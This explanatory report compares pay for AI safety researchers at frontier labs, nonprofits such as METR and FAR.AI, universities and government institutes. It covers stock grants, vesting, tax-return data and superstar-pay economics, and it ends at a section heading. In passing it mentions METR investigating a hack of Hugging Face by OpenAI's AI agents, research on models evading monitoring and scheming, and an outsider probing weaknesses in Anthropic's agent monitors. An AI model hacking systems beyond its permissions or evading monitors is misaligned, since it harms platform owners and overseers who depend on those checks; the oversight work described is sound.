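# Pay gaps between frontier AI labs and the nonprofits, universities and governments that study and oversee them

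## Who employs AI safety researchers, and how does each employer pay them?

AI safety research is the study of how advanced AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Much of the work is technical, such as testing what a model can do, looking inside it for the causes of its behaviour, and trying to make it act as its developers intend (known as alignment). In 2025, perhaps 600 people worldwide did technical safety work full time, and another 500 or so worked in policy and other non-technical roles. Most of them work for an AI company, a nonprofit, a university or a government institute. These employers compete for many of the same people and pay them in very different ways.

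### The employers

A frontier lab is a company that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. Safety researchers at a lab can work on the company's own models, including unreleased ones. The duties in Google DeepMind's 2026 job posting *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* include devising new alignment methods, studying alignment failures, and building control systems, which limit the damage a model could do if its aims turned out to be wrong. Another of the company's postings, *Research Engineer, Frontier Safety Mitigations, DeepMind*, is for someone to write tests of whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

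Nonprofits do some of the same testing from outside. METR, based in Berkeley, California, measures what AI systems can do on their own and how well they can evade monitoring. In 2026 it investigated a hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, by OpenAI's AI agents, and assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic.

University researchers, such as those at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, publish papers, teach and train doctoral students. They have more freedom to choose their questions than most lab staff, but usually less computing power.

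Government institutes test models on the public's behalf. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, has more than 100 technical staff and examines leading models before and after release. Its American counterpart, CAISSI, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes work that centres on national security, specifically whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with biological or chemical weapons, and what foreign models can do. CAISSI relies on voluntary agreements with developers. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, when the center was still called CAISI.

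People move between these employers. AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, used to lead the governance team at OpenAI. Its chief scientist and its research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford.

### What a pay package contains

Base salary is the fixed yearly amount. A bonus is usually a percentage of base. Google DeepMind's alignment posting has a 15% target, which would add $30,000 to a $200,000 salary. Total compensation is the sum of a year's base, bonus and the value of stock received or vesting in that year. It normally excludes pension contributions and benefits, which can be worth a good deal. METR's *Careers* page lists health insurance, 21 weeks of parental leave and a full match of retirement savings up to 8% of salary, so an employee on $200,000 who saved $16,000 would get another $16,000 from METR. Public employers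 often have better pensions than private ones, so comparing salaries alone makes their pay look worse than it is.

Stock comes in two main forms. A company may give an employee shares, usually as units that turn into shares on set dates, or options, each of which is a right to buy one share at a fixed price, however high the market price goes. When Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026, its employees held around 1.8 billion options to buy shares at an average price of $2.91, according to *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026). New investors paid $83 a share, so each option was worth about $80 on average before tax.

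Staff at a private company can't easily sell their shares, because there is no open market for them. They mostly wait for a tender offer, an arranged sale in which they may sell some of their holding. Fortune (2024) reported that at the end of 2024 the Japanese group SoftBank agreed to buy $1.6 billion of stock from OpenAI staff at $210 a share, out of as much as $2 billion eligible for sale. A stock market listing (an initial public offering, or IPO) makes selling easier, though only in stages. *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth over…* (Fore, 2026) reported that Anthropic staff other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first trading day, and that another 35% would become eligible after the company's 2026 earnings. Vesting schedules and lockups, which are temporary bans on selling after a listing, restrict the rest, according to International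 Business Times' *Anthropic's IPO Creates About 5,100 Paper Millionaires* (2026). Some employees could wait years for full access to their stock.

### How a stock grant vests

Employees usually gain ownership of a stock grant gradually, on a vesting schedule, and normally lose the unvested part if they leave early. Walker, in *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees*, treats a four-year schedule with a one-year cliff as standard among startups. *Why OpenAI Is Abandoning Vesting Cliffs in the Race for AI Talent*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, explains that under such a cliff, an employee who leaves before the first anniversary gets no equity. Labs have been loosening these terms. OpenAI halved its cliff to six months in April 2025 and had abolished it by December, according to Fortune (2025), which attributed the change to competition for staff.

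In a hypothetical example, a lab hires a researcher on a base salary of $250,000, with no bonus, and grants her 8,000 shares that vest in four equal yearly blocks. Each share is worth $100 at the time, so the grant is worth $800,000 on paper, or $200,000 a year. A nonprofit had offered her the same salary and no stock. After the first year, the share price starts to climb.

| End of year | Shares vesting | Share price | Value vesting that year | Value still unvested |
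|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | $100 | $200,000 | $600,000 |
| 2 | 2,000 | $200 | $400,000 | $800,000 |
| 3 | 2,000 | $300 | $600,000 | $600,000 |
| 4 | 2,000 | $300 | $600,000 | $0 |

If she leaves after two years, halfway through the schedule, she keeps 4,000 shares worth $800,000 and forfeits another 4,000 worth the same. The forfeited shares are worth as much as the whole grant was when she signed, and they would have been worth $1.2 million if she had stayed to the end.

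A researcher who leaves an AI company keeps her vested shares, so she still gains or loses money as the share price changes. These shares, called retained equity, can become an obstacle if her next job is to oversee that company.

The gap between what she would earn at the lab and at the nonprofit grows from $200,000 in the first year ($450,000 against $250,000) to $600,000 in the third ($850,000 against $250,000), although neither employer has changed its base salary. A nonprofit that had matched the lab's original package with $450,000 in cash would now pay her $400,000 a year less than the lab. To keep up, it would have to promise raises tied to the lab's share price.

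The gain depends heavily on when she joined. A colleague who arrives in year three with a grant of the same dollar value gets about 2,700 shares instead of 8,000, and profits only from later price rises. Prices can also fall. SpaceX, which owns xAI, closed at $118.24 on 23 July 2026, below its IPO price of $135, according to a market note beside The Information's *Anthropic Considers Unusual Plan for Employee Stock Sales After It Goes Public*. Options are riskier than shares, because an option to buy at $135 is not worth using when the share sells for $118.

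### What limits pay at each employer

Labs pay salaries largely out of investors' money and, increasingly, revenue, neither of which is scarce at the moment. Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Paying staff in stock doesn't require cash. The company issues new shares, which leaves each existing shareholder with a slightly smaller fraction of the firm. Shareholders will accept a lot of this dilution while they expect the company to keep growing. Stock pay is therefore limited by how much of the company investors will let staff own, and a rising valuation makes any given stake worth more.

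A nonprofit has no owners, so it has no shares to give employees. Its money comes from grants and donations that funders may not renew, so it has to keep raising money to sustain high salaries. US tax law also limits a charity's pay to what is reasonable for the work. Boards can justify high salaries by pointing to what similar employers pay, but they cannot offer the potential gains of a stock grant.

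Universities limit pay partly to keep it fair between colleagues. Pay scales or bands cover many departments, so a dean who makes an exception for machine learning has to justify it to colleagues in fields such as chemistry. Sought-after professors can negotiate, but doctoral students on standard stipends mostly cannot. Outside grants offer limited help because funders commonly restrict how much salary a grant may cover.

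Law or central pay guidance sets government pay bands, and US federal pay scales also have statutory ceilings. There are exceptions, such as the allowance that AISI adds to base pay for scarce technical skills. Even without these limits, AISI would need a far larger budget to match OpenAI's pay. AISI reports funding of £66 million per financial year, less than $100 million at the exchange rates of recent years. OpenAI's stock-based compensation averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, according to Fortune (2026), citing the *Wall Street Journal*. Giving 100 AISI researchers that much on top of their salaries would cost $150 million a year in cash.

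### Where pay figures come from

The most common mistake in comparing pay at these employers is to compare base salary at one with total compensation at another. METR advertises base salaries "competitive with top AI labs", which may well be accurate, but its list of benefits contains no stock. Someone who mistook this for a claim about total compensation would conclude that the gap had closed. Comparisons need to use the same measure for both employers, which is difficult because every common source of pay data leaves something out.

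Job postings mostly show base salary. Google DeepMind's alignment posting gives a US range of $174,000 to $253,000 and mentions equity without an amount. In its Frontier Safety Mitigations posting, the company states that the listed pay excludes bonus, equity and benefits. Postings also show what a lab offers rather than what it pays. The people a lab wants most may never see a posting, because the lab approaches them directly and negotiates their pay.

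Form 990, a public return that most tax-exempt organisations file each year, is a better source for American nonprofits. It lists what the organisation actually paid its named directors, officers and key employees, and up to five of its other highest-paid staff above a threshold. Junior researchers' salaries rarely appear, and the figures are often one or two years old when they become public. Lab pay changes within months, so that delay alone can distort a comparison.

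Levels.fyi and similar websites collect pay reports from employees, usually with base, bonus and stock listed separately, as a fair comparison requires. But the contributors are self-selected, and there are few safety researchers, so the median for a job title may be based on only a handful of entries. At private companies, the reported value of stock also depends on which share price the contributor used.

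Company accounts are more authoritative but easier to misread. A firm that wants to list in the United States must file a registration statement that includes its finances, as Anthropic did with its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October. Private companies publish much less. TechSpot reported that the OpenAI average came from data the company shared with investors, and OpenAI declined to comment on it. Such an average covers everyone from researchers to lawyers and salespeople, and a few enormous grants can pull it far above what a typical employee gets. The stock expense in a company's accounts can also differ from what employees receive that year, because US accounting rules generally require a company to value a stock grant at its price on the day of the grant and spread that cost over the vesting period. For the invented researcher, the accounts would show a stock expense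 of $200,000 in year three, when she received $600,000.

News reports of staff wealth should not be compared with annual salaries. Fore divided an estimated $232 billion in employee holdings at Anthropic by 5,300 employees and got roughly $44 million each. Employees had accumulated that wealth over several years, much of it through a rising share price.

Administrative earnings records, which government statisticians compile from tax and social insurance filings, avoid most of these selection problems because they cover nearly everyone with a payroll job. They also link a person's earnings from one employer to the next. They usually count stock as pay when it becomes taxable as wages. At private companies this often happens only when the company lists or is sold, so several years of stock can appear in a single year's earnings, and any later gain is not recorded as wages. Access is restricted,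 and the data arrive years late. Researchers can use them to study how many computer scientists left universities for industry over a decade and how much more they earned, but a nonprofit can't use them to work out what salary it has to offer now.

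## What do frontier labs pay, and why so much?

OpenAI gave its average employee $1.5 million in stock in 2025, on top of salary. Fore (2026), in *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*, put the company's staff at roughly 4,000, for a total of about $6 billion, or 46% of revenue. The Decoder's *OpenAI's stock compensation averages $1.5 million per employee* says these figures are based on projections, not final accounts. The revenue projection seems to have been accurate, since Zitron (2026), in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025*, reported audited revenue of $13.07 billion, 46% of which is also about $6 billion. But Zitron gave no audited figure for stock pay, and OpenAI's June 2026 application to list on the stock market was confidential, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*.

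Tech startups have long paid their staff in stock, but never on this scale. OpenAI's average stock pay per employee is 34 times that of 18 other large tech companies around the time they went public, according to *OpenAI Sets Record for Employee Stock Compensation* by the NCEO, an American nonprofit that studies employee ownership. That implies the other companies averaged about $44,000 per employee. By The Decoder's figures, they spent about 6% of revenue on stock pay in the year before going public. Google spent 14.6% and the data company Palantir 32.6%.

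OpenAI's stock pay is growing, but more slowly than its revenue. Muppidi reported in *OpenAI’s Stock Compensation Reflect Steep Costs of Talent Wars* that stock pay was $4.4 billion in 2024, or 119% of revenue. A year later, stock pay was more than a third higher, while revenue had more than tripled. The company expects its compensation costs to rise by $3 billion a year through 2030.

Anthropic's figures are newer and come from a public filing. *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026) reports that the company spent that amount on employee compensation in the third quarter of 2026, or $106,920 per employee per month. That is about $1.28 million a year. This figure presumably includes salaries and benefits, so it isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's $1.5 million, which is stock alone. The average appears to use the headcount at the end of September, which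 was 5,300 according to *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026). If Anthropic was hiring throughout the quarter, the true average was somewhat higher.

Other numbers in the filing allow a rough estimate of how much of this was stock. In the third quarter, Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17 billion, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Its adjusted operating margin was 15%, or a profit of about $2.55 billion, which leaves out stock pay and $2 billion in charges for matching employees' donations to charity. If it leaves out nothing else, stock pay was about $1.1 billion, or roughly $840,000 per employee at an annual rate. That would leave around $440,000 per employee for salary, bonus, benefits and any payroll taxes in the total. Rounding in the published margin alone could move the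 $1.1 billion estimate by $85 million in either direction.

On this estimate, stock pay equaled about 7% of Anthropic's revenue, close to the norm for tech companies before they go public. Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in a year, so it can pay its staff close to what OpenAI does without much financial strain. Slower growth at the labs could change that, but for now there is little sign that they will have to cut pay to a level nonprofits could match.

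### From the average to a safety researcher

A typical safety researcher probably earns less than these averages suggest. OpenAI has not published the distribution, but if, for example, 100 of its 4,000 employees accounted for $20 million each in 2025, they would make up $2 billion of the $6 billion, and the average for the other 3,900 would be just over $1 million.

For staff who joined early, the accounts instead understate pay, because they leave out any rise in the share price after the grant. Anthropic's offer price of $83 a share valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*), and the shares opened at $111.50 (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). Stock worth $100,000 at the offer price was worth $134,000 at the opening, and none of that $34,000 gain will ever appear as a compensation expense. Private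 companies also often grant share units that vest only if the company lists or is sold. Accounting rules generally keep the cost of these units out of the accounts until then, so any that Anthropic had granted would be missing from its third-quarter figures.

Tim Tully, a partner at the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, told *Fortune* in 2025 that stock grants for research scientists can range from $2 million to $4 million at a Series D startup, one that has raised about four large rounds of investment. Such grants usually vest over four years, so that is $500,000 to $1 million a year. *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, estimates that most researchers at frontier labs earn around $1 million a year in total. The estimate draws on pay that OpenAI researchers at two grades, L4 and L5, reported to Levels.fyi, and self-reported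 pay may be inaccurate. Still, $1 million is a better guess for an established researcher than $1.5 million plus salary.

The salaries in safety postings are much smaller. Google DeepMind's alignment posting offers up to about $291,000 in cash, including the target bonus. Press reports in mid-2026 described an OpenAI safety posting at $445,000. Fore found in February 2026 that salaries for many OpenAI roles started at just over $200,000, plus equity. Anthropic seems to spend about $440,000 per employee on everything except stock. That figure is not a safety salary, but it suggests that cash pay there is also high.

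A nonprofit that matched the $445,000 salary could still be more than half a million dollars a year short of the lab's total compensation.

### Superstar pay

Epoch AI estimates that pay within the profession ranges from about $50,000 a year for postdocs (researchers on short contracts after a doctorate) to over $30 million for the top few people at frontier labs, about 600 times as much. The lower figure comes from US National Science Foundation data and is fairly reliable. The upper one comes from news reports, which tend to cover the most extreme deals.

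One explanation for the high pay is that the best researchers are far better than their peers. They may be unusually good at judging which experiments are worth running, or be able to change many parts of a training run at once and have it work. Epoch AI considers this explanation incomplete, because even small differences in ability can lead to large differences in pay. The economist Sherwin Rosen called this the superstar effect, and it depends on two conditions.

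One condition is that a single person's work can reach a very large market. Any number of people can watch the same film, whereas a plumber can fix only one sink at a time. This shows up in US wage data, where an actor at the 90th percentile earns 4.2 times as much as the median actor, compared with 1.4 times for truck drivers. The other condition is that a larger number of people can't easily substitute for one better person. Someone who misses a Taylor Swift concert can't really make up for it by going to two Ed Sheeran concerts.

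A small difference in skill can lead to a large difference in pay. Suppose a lab earns $10 billion a year and has room for only one more researcher on a project. A good researcher would raise its revenue by 1%, or $100 million, and a slightly better one would raise it by 1.1%, or $110 million. Plenty of good researchers will take the job for $1 million, so that is what the lab pays them. But it would be willing to pay the better one up to $11 million, eleven times as much for work that is 10% more valuable, because she would bring in an extra $10 million.

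This result requires both conditions. At a company with $10 million in revenue, the same edge would be worth only $10,000 a year. And if the lab could gain another 1% by adding a second good researcher, it would hire more good researchers at $1 million each instead of paying such a premium, and the better one would be worth about $1.1 million.

AI research plausibly meets both conditions. ChatGPT has almost a billion users, all served by the same few models, so one improvement can reach all of them. Extra researchers are a poor substitute for better ones because a lab has limited computing power for experiments. In Epoch AI's illustration, a lab can run ten large experiments at a time. A very good researcher learns something useful from two of them and a superstar from three. Hiring more very good researchers doesn't help much, because they get the same two insights.

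OpenAI's accounts give a sense of how much money such judgement directs. In 2025 the company paid Microsoft $10.59 billion for research and development, which Zitron believes was most likely the cost of training models. If one researcher's choices made that spending just 1% more productive, the gain would be worth over $100 million a year, far more than a salary of several million dollars.

Racing between labs increases the pay premium. Labs hope to automate a large share of human work, and Epoch AI suggests the prize for the winner could be tens of trillions of dollars a year. If it were $10 trillion, raising a lab's chance of winning by one in 100,000 would be worth $100 million. Some of that value comes from reducing rivals' chances. Labs may therefore bid more for researchers than their work is worth to society, much as high-frequency traders spend heavily to be a fraction of a second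 faster than each other.

A researcher who earns a hundred times as much as a colleague is therefore not necessarily a hundred times as able. Nobody knows how much more able she is, because there is no good way to measure a researcher's quality. The AI research tasks in METR's RE-Bench are small and isolated, unlike a project with millions of lines of code and dozens of collaborators. Other explanations also fit the pay data. Top researchers often manage teams, and they know the results of expensive experiments that competitors haven't run. If research requires several skills whose effects multiply, the few people who are strong in all of them really would be far more productive than the rest, and the distribution of pay would be similar. The labs could also be wrong about how much quality matters.

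Epoch AI has shown only that the gap in ability could be small, but that possibility still matters to employers outside the labs. If much of the premium comes from the size of the labs' market, a nonprofit or a government institute could hire people just below the top for a small fraction of the pay and lose little in skill. If the premium comes from differences in productivity, or from knowledge of unpublished experiments, those people would be worse substitutes.

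### Meta's offers, and where safety staff fit in

The best-known examples of superstar pay are Meta's offers to researchers at rival labs in 2025. Epoch AI mentions alleged packages of $100 million, and The Decoder reported offers in the hundreds of millions and said that more than 20 OpenAI employees had left for Meta. One recruit, whose package was reportedly worth over $1 billion, left in September 2026 after only a year, according to Kabir. Very few people received such offers, and a reported package is not the same as money received. But the offers also affected other employees' pay, as OpenAI responded by signalling that it would give some of them raises.

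It is less clear whether labs pay safety researchers on the same scale as the people who make models more capable, because the company-wide averages don't separate the two groups. The scales are probably similar for most staff. Many safety researchers can train and modify large models, so a lab that paid much less for safety work would have trouble keeping them from moving to its other teams. The $445,000 posting is consistent with this, although it is a single salary and doesn't show how much stock came with it.

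The highest-paid safety researchers may well earn less than other top researchers. The superstar premium depends on how much a person adds to a lab's revenue or to its chance of winning the race. Safety work can add to both, since customers won't rely on a model that deletes their files, but much of it aims to prevent harm to people who aren't customers. A lab gains less from that work than society does, so it has less reason to pay tens of millions of dollars for the person who does it best. For most safety researchers considering a nonprofit job, the relevant comparison is therefore a lab package of around $1 million a year, not $30 million.

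## How close can safety nonprofits come to lab pay?

METR has caught up with the labs on base salary. In mid-2026 its lowest salary offer for technical researchers was about $286,000, more than the highest base salary in Google DeepMind's alignment posting ($253,000). Most other safety nonprofits pay far less than METR, and no nonprofit can give its staff equity in the organization.

### METR's salaries since 2024

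In 2024, METR offered research engineers $180,000 to $420,000 and research scientists $158,000 to $365,000. By December 2025, its posting *(Senior) Research Engineer / Research Scientist* listed a single range of $250,000 to $450,000 for both jobs. A broader posting from March 2026, *Member of Technical Staff, Research*, had the same range. By June, METR (2026) had raised it to $285,548 to $503,116 and was open to paying exceptional researchers much more.

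Security specialists can earn even more. In late August 2026, METR offered $402,048 to $578,583 for a *Member of Technical Staff, Cyberforensics* to investigate AI incidents from inside the labs. In September, it offered the same range for a *Chief Information Security Officer*. An undated posting, probably from about the same time, offered $328,000 to $579,000 for a *Platform Engineer, Application Security*. The 2024 and June 2026 figures come from METR's own pages, and the others from copies of its postings on job boards.

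Since 2024, METR's minimum salary for a research engineer has risen by 59% and its maximum by 20%. METR was already advertising a salary above $500,000 in about 2024, for a management job at $209,000 to $555,000, so its highest advertised salary has grown by only 4%. The higher minimum could mean that METR pays junior researchers more, or that it has stopped advertising for them. The first seems more likely, because METR was still hiring people out of top PhD programmes in 2026, according to its *June 2026 progress report* (2026).

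METR describes its base salaries as competitive with those of top AI labs, and publicly available figures support this. The OpenAI safety job advertised at $445,000 falls within METR's range, as does the roughly $440,000 per employee that Anthropic seems to spend on everything except stock, although that figure includes bonuses and benefits. The labs may pay more than these amounts to people they recruit directly. METR was more explicit about leaving out stock in a general application form, created in January 2023 and still online in June 2026, which described pay as competitive with Bay Area tech jobs "(excluding equity)".

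### What other safety organisations pay

Among the other nonprofits, Transluce comes closest to METR in pay. The San Francisco lab has about 20 staff and builds tools for understanding and testing AI models. In May 2026 it offered $250,000 to $500,000 for a Research Scientist/Research Engineer, and it later advertised an engineering job starting at $310,000.

FAR.AI, a research institute in Berkeley with more than 30 staff, pays much less. It offers up to $250,000 in its *Senior Research Engineer* listing and up to $190,000 in its *Research Scientist* listing. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, offered at most $200,000 in its *Research Engineer* listing. Apollo Research, in London, tests whether AI models scheme, or hide their real aims from the people overseeing them. It stopped being a nonprofit in January 2026, and its *Research Scientist/Engineer (Evaluations)* listing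 includes equity as well as salary.

| Organisation | Job | Place | Advertised in | Salary range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Member of technical staff | Berkeley | June 2026 | $286,000–$503,000 |
| Transluce | Research scientist or engineer | San Francisco | May 2026 | $250,000–$500,000 |
| FAR.AI | Senior research engineer | Berkeley or remote | June 2026 | $150,000–$250,000 |
| FAR.AI | Research scientist | Berkeley or remote | April 2026 | $120,000–$190,000 |
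| Center for AI Safety | Research engineer | San Francisco | Spring 2026 | $140,000–$200,000 |
| Apollo Research (a company) | Evaluations researcher | London | Early 2026 | £100,000–£200,000 (about $135,000–$270,000) plus equity |

METR's lowest salary is higher than FAR.AI's highest, even for senior engineers, although both organisations are in Berkeley. Differences between the jobs explain part of the gap. FAR.AI also hires remotely around the world and adjusts pay for location, and the Center for AI Safety's job is junior. FAR.AI's figures may be out of date too, because its postings describe work on GPT-5, released in August 2025, as recent. But these differences seem unlikely to account for the whole gap.

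Redwood Research, a Berkeley nonprofit that works on keeping AI systems under control even if they try to resist, lists technical jobs on its careers page without salaries. Its *Member of Technical Staff* listing gives no salary range either. Tax returns are the best public evidence of what an organisation like this pays.

### What the tax returns show

Ryan Kidd of MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers, collected pay figures for many nonprofits while MATS was reviewing its own salaries. His dataset covers 2019 to 2023 and includes AI safety organisations and others linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. He took the figures from Nonprofit Explorer, a free database of American nonprofits' Form 990 tax returns run by the news organisation ProPublica.

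The most common pay in the 2023 data was about $178,000. Kidd found that the figures roughly follow a lognormal distribution, in which a few values are much higher than the rest. The most common value in such a distribution is lower than the median, so more than half of the people listed earned over $178,000.

These people are not typical employees, because Form 990 mainly lists an organisation's leaders and a few of its best-paid staff. Kidd argued, plausibly, that leaving out people below the form's $100,000 threshold has little effect on the medians, since the most common salary is well above that. But the form also leaves out many people above the threshold. At a nonprofit with 30 researchers on $150,000 each, most would not be listed. The typical researcher in 2023 therefore probably earned less than the dataset suggests.

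Kidd left out OpenAI's nonprofit because he didn't consider it a safety nonprofit and its best-paid staff almost certainly worked for the for-profit company. He included Open Philanthropy, a large funder of safety research, but counted only the staff of its nonprofit arm, though its highest-paid people probably worked for a separate company.

Kidd's most useful finding is that nonprofits of similar size, such as Redwood Research and FAR.AI, paid very different amounts for equivalent jobs. He suspected that the main reason was differences in funding, and that inconsistent pay policies might also contribute. The 2026 postings fit this explanation. A company that pays well below its competitors usually loses staff until it raises salaries. A nonprofit can raise salaries only if its donors fund the increase, so large differences can last for years.

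### A four-year comparison

Suppose METR offers a researcher $503,000 a year, the top of its mid-2026 range, and a lab offers her the same salary plus $2 million in stock that vests over four years. That grant is at the low end of what the investor Tim Tully described for research scientists at late-stage startups. The stock brings her lab pay to about $1 million a year, in line with Epoch AI's estimate for most frontier lab researchers.

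The table leaves out raises, bonuses, benefits and taxes. It assumes she stays for four years and keeps all her shares until the end.

| What happens to the stock | METR, four-year total | Lab, four-year total | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| It becomes worthless | $2.0 million | $2.0 million | $0 |
| Its price stays flat | $2.0 million | $4.0 million | $2.0 million |
| Its price triples | $2.0 million | $8.0 million | $6.0 million |

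The salaries are equal, so the whole difference is stock. If each outcome were equally likely, the lab job would be worth about $2.7 million more on average. She might reasonably value the stock at less than its market price, because it is risky and she may not be able to sell it for years. Even if she counted it at half its value, the lab job would still be worth $1 million more if the price stayed flat.

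A higher salary at METR than at the lab would not change this much. If the lab paid $445,000, as in the OpenAI posting, METR would pay her $58,000 more each year, or $232,000 over four years. The lab's stock would still have to lose 88% of its value before the METR job paid better overall.

How likely an employee's stock is to end up worthless depends on whether it comes as shares or options. Anthropic has so much cash that its shares are unlikely to become worthless within four years, but a new employee's options could be worth nothing if the share price fell even slightly.

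At other nonprofits, salary is a large part of the gap too. Over four years, a senior engineer earning FAR.AI's maximum of $250,000 would make about $1 million less than a counterpart at a lab even if the lab's stock became worthless, and $3 million less if the stock price stayed flat.

### What nonprofits can offer instead of shares

A share entitles its owner to part of a company's profits, and to part of whatever is left if the company is sold or closed. American charities with 501(c)(3) status, such as FAR.AI, may not distribute profits to insiders, and if they close, their remaining assets must go to charitable purposes. A share in one would therefore bring its owner no income, and nobody would have a reason to buy it.

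A nonprofit could try to imitate lab stock by paying a cash bonus that rises with a lab's share price. This would undermine the independence of an organisation that evaluates labs, because its researchers would lose money whenever they published something that worried the lab's investors.

Nonprofits compete with cash and benefits. METR's package includes free lunches and dinners at the office, a stipend for moving to the Bay Area, an annual Uber budget, and money for training and mental health care. These benefits are worth little next to a $2 million stock grant, and labs offer many of them too.

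Visas may matter more. Most companies that want to hire a foreign researcher on an H-1B, the main American visa for skilled workers, have to enter an annual lottery. As a nonprofit, METR is exempt and can sponsor a visa without it. That could be worth more than company stock to a researcher who can't otherwise work in the United States.

A safety nonprofit can also become a for-profit company. In *Apollo Research is becoming a PBC*, Apollo Research (2026) announced that it would leave the charity that had sponsored it and become a public benefit corporation, a company whose charter commits it to a social purpose alongside profit. The new company had to buy the nonprofit's intellectual property at a price set by an outside firm. Apollo Research then raised money from investors to build products that monitor AI agents.

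Apollo Research said it made the change because it expected demand for its work to outgrow what a nonprofit could supply. It did not cite the ability to offer equity, although that helps with recruitment. Luthien, a smaller safety organisation, also decided to become a public benefit corporation, saying that grants arrived too slowly and that its startup accelerator accepted only for-profits.

Equity in a safety company is also a poor substitute for equity in a lab. Apollo Research had only just raised its first round of investment, so its shares could easily end up worthless. Shares can also create a conflict of interest, because staff who test a lab's models may profit if the lab becomes a customer. Apollo Research has reserved a board seat for an independent director who may put its mission ahead of other considerations, and it plans a second as the board grows. This may help, but staff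 who own shares will still gain from sales.

### Should nonprofits pay this much?

Good researchers are scarce, and independent testing may soon need many more of them. *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026) describes a Massachusetts bill that would require yearly audits of AI companies and an independent assessment of their models' catastrophic risks about every four months. Labs want to hire most of the people who could do this work. If nonprofits pay too little, they will tend to get researchers whom the labs turned down or who already have enough money to accept a low salary.

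Fairness is another argument for higher pay. In the example above, the researcher who chooses METR gives up $2 million over four years if the lab's stock price stays flat, which is already a large donation to AI safety. It seems unreasonable to ask her for another $1 million by paying her half as much, especially if she has a family to support in one of the most expensive parts of the United States.

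The main argument against high pay is that donors could spend the money on something else. For $5 million a year, a donor could pay about ten researchers at the top of METR's pay range, or 20 senior engineers at the top of FAR.AI's. Hiring the ten is justified only if they achieve more than the 20 would.

Nonprofits may sometimes do better to hire a few highly skilled researchers than a larger number of cheaper ones. METR's incident investigators work inside a lab for up to several weeks at a time, usually in groups of two to five. In March 2026 a single METR employee found several new weaknesses in Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents after attacking them for three weeks, according to METR's *Updates*. A lab will let only a few outsiders see systems like these, so a nonprofit can't make up for a weaker investigator by sending ten more. Research on publicly available models has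 no such limit, so a larger number of cheaper researchers may well be the better choice there.

METR can afford its current salaries, but few other nonprofits could raise as much money. 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider article, reports that METR had 35 staff in August 2026 and had raised commitments of about $71 million in the previous six months. Paying each of them $503,000 would cost $17.6 million a year, so the commitments would cover four years of salaries, or two years at $1 million each, if METR spent nothing on computing or anything else.

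High pay might also attract people who care more about the money than the mission, which is a concern at many charities. It is less of a concern at safety nonprofits, because someone who mainly wanted money would take the lab job.

A more serious worry is that nonprofits will bid staff away from each other. In late 2025, MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and found that safety organisations were short of senior researchers who could supervise junior ones. Training more takes years. If METR hires a senior researcher from FAR.AI for twice the salary, the number of safety researchers stays the same. The field gains only if she is more useful at METR, and the junior staff she was training lose their supervisor. If FAR.AI then raises salaries to keep the rest of its team, donors pay more for the same work.

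How much of this happens depends on where the recruits come from, and people disagree about where METR's came from. Its founder, Beth Barnes, wrote in an online discussion that only two or three of its employees had been in full-time technical safety jobs when they joined. A critic replied that about half the people on its staff list had been around the AI safety community for four to eight years, and would probably be working on a related project if METR didn't exist. Both could be right, because Barnes counted only people who left technical safety jobs, while the critic also counted students, grantmakers and people looking for projects.

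They agreed, however, that Anthropic had drawn away more safety talent than METR had. This weakens the case for holding nonprofit salaries down. Nonprofits that agreed to cap pay would probably break American antitrust law, which bans employers from agreeing to fix wages. Even if a cap were legal and stopped nonprofits from outbidding each other, the labs could still outbid them all.

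## How large is the gap for university researchers, and what follows when they leave?

Most American computing professors earn less than METR's mid-2026 minimum salary for technical researchers, about $286,000, let alone what a frontier lab pays. The median salary for a full professor was $203,943 in 2025, according to the Computing Research Association's *Faculty Salaries*, part of its yearly Taulbee Survey of departments that award PhDs.

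| Position | Median salary, 2025 | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Postdoc | $66,504 | $79,466 |
| Assistant professor | $131,032 | $156,271 |
| Associate professor | $149,014 | $183,724 |
| Full professor | $203,943 | $272,983 |

These are all nine-month salaries. Many professors add summer pay from research grants, and three summer months at the same rate would bring the median full professor to about $272,000. The percentiles are based on departments' averages, so they don't show how much the highest-paid professors earn. They also cover all of computing, and AI professors may earn more than the figures in the table. The Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025* reports a 62% response rate for its main questionnaire.

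Computing professors earn only a little more than colleagues in other subjects. Across all fields, full professors at American doctoral universities averaged $181,273 in 2024–25, according to The EDU Ledger's *Faculty salaries show modest gains but remain below prepandemic levels*. Most British universities pay staff below the rank of professor on a national scale, whatever their subject.

Epoch AI estimates that an established lab researcher makes around $1 million a year. That is about five times the median full professor's salary, nearly eight times an assistant professor's and 15 times a postdoc's.

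### How the gap grew

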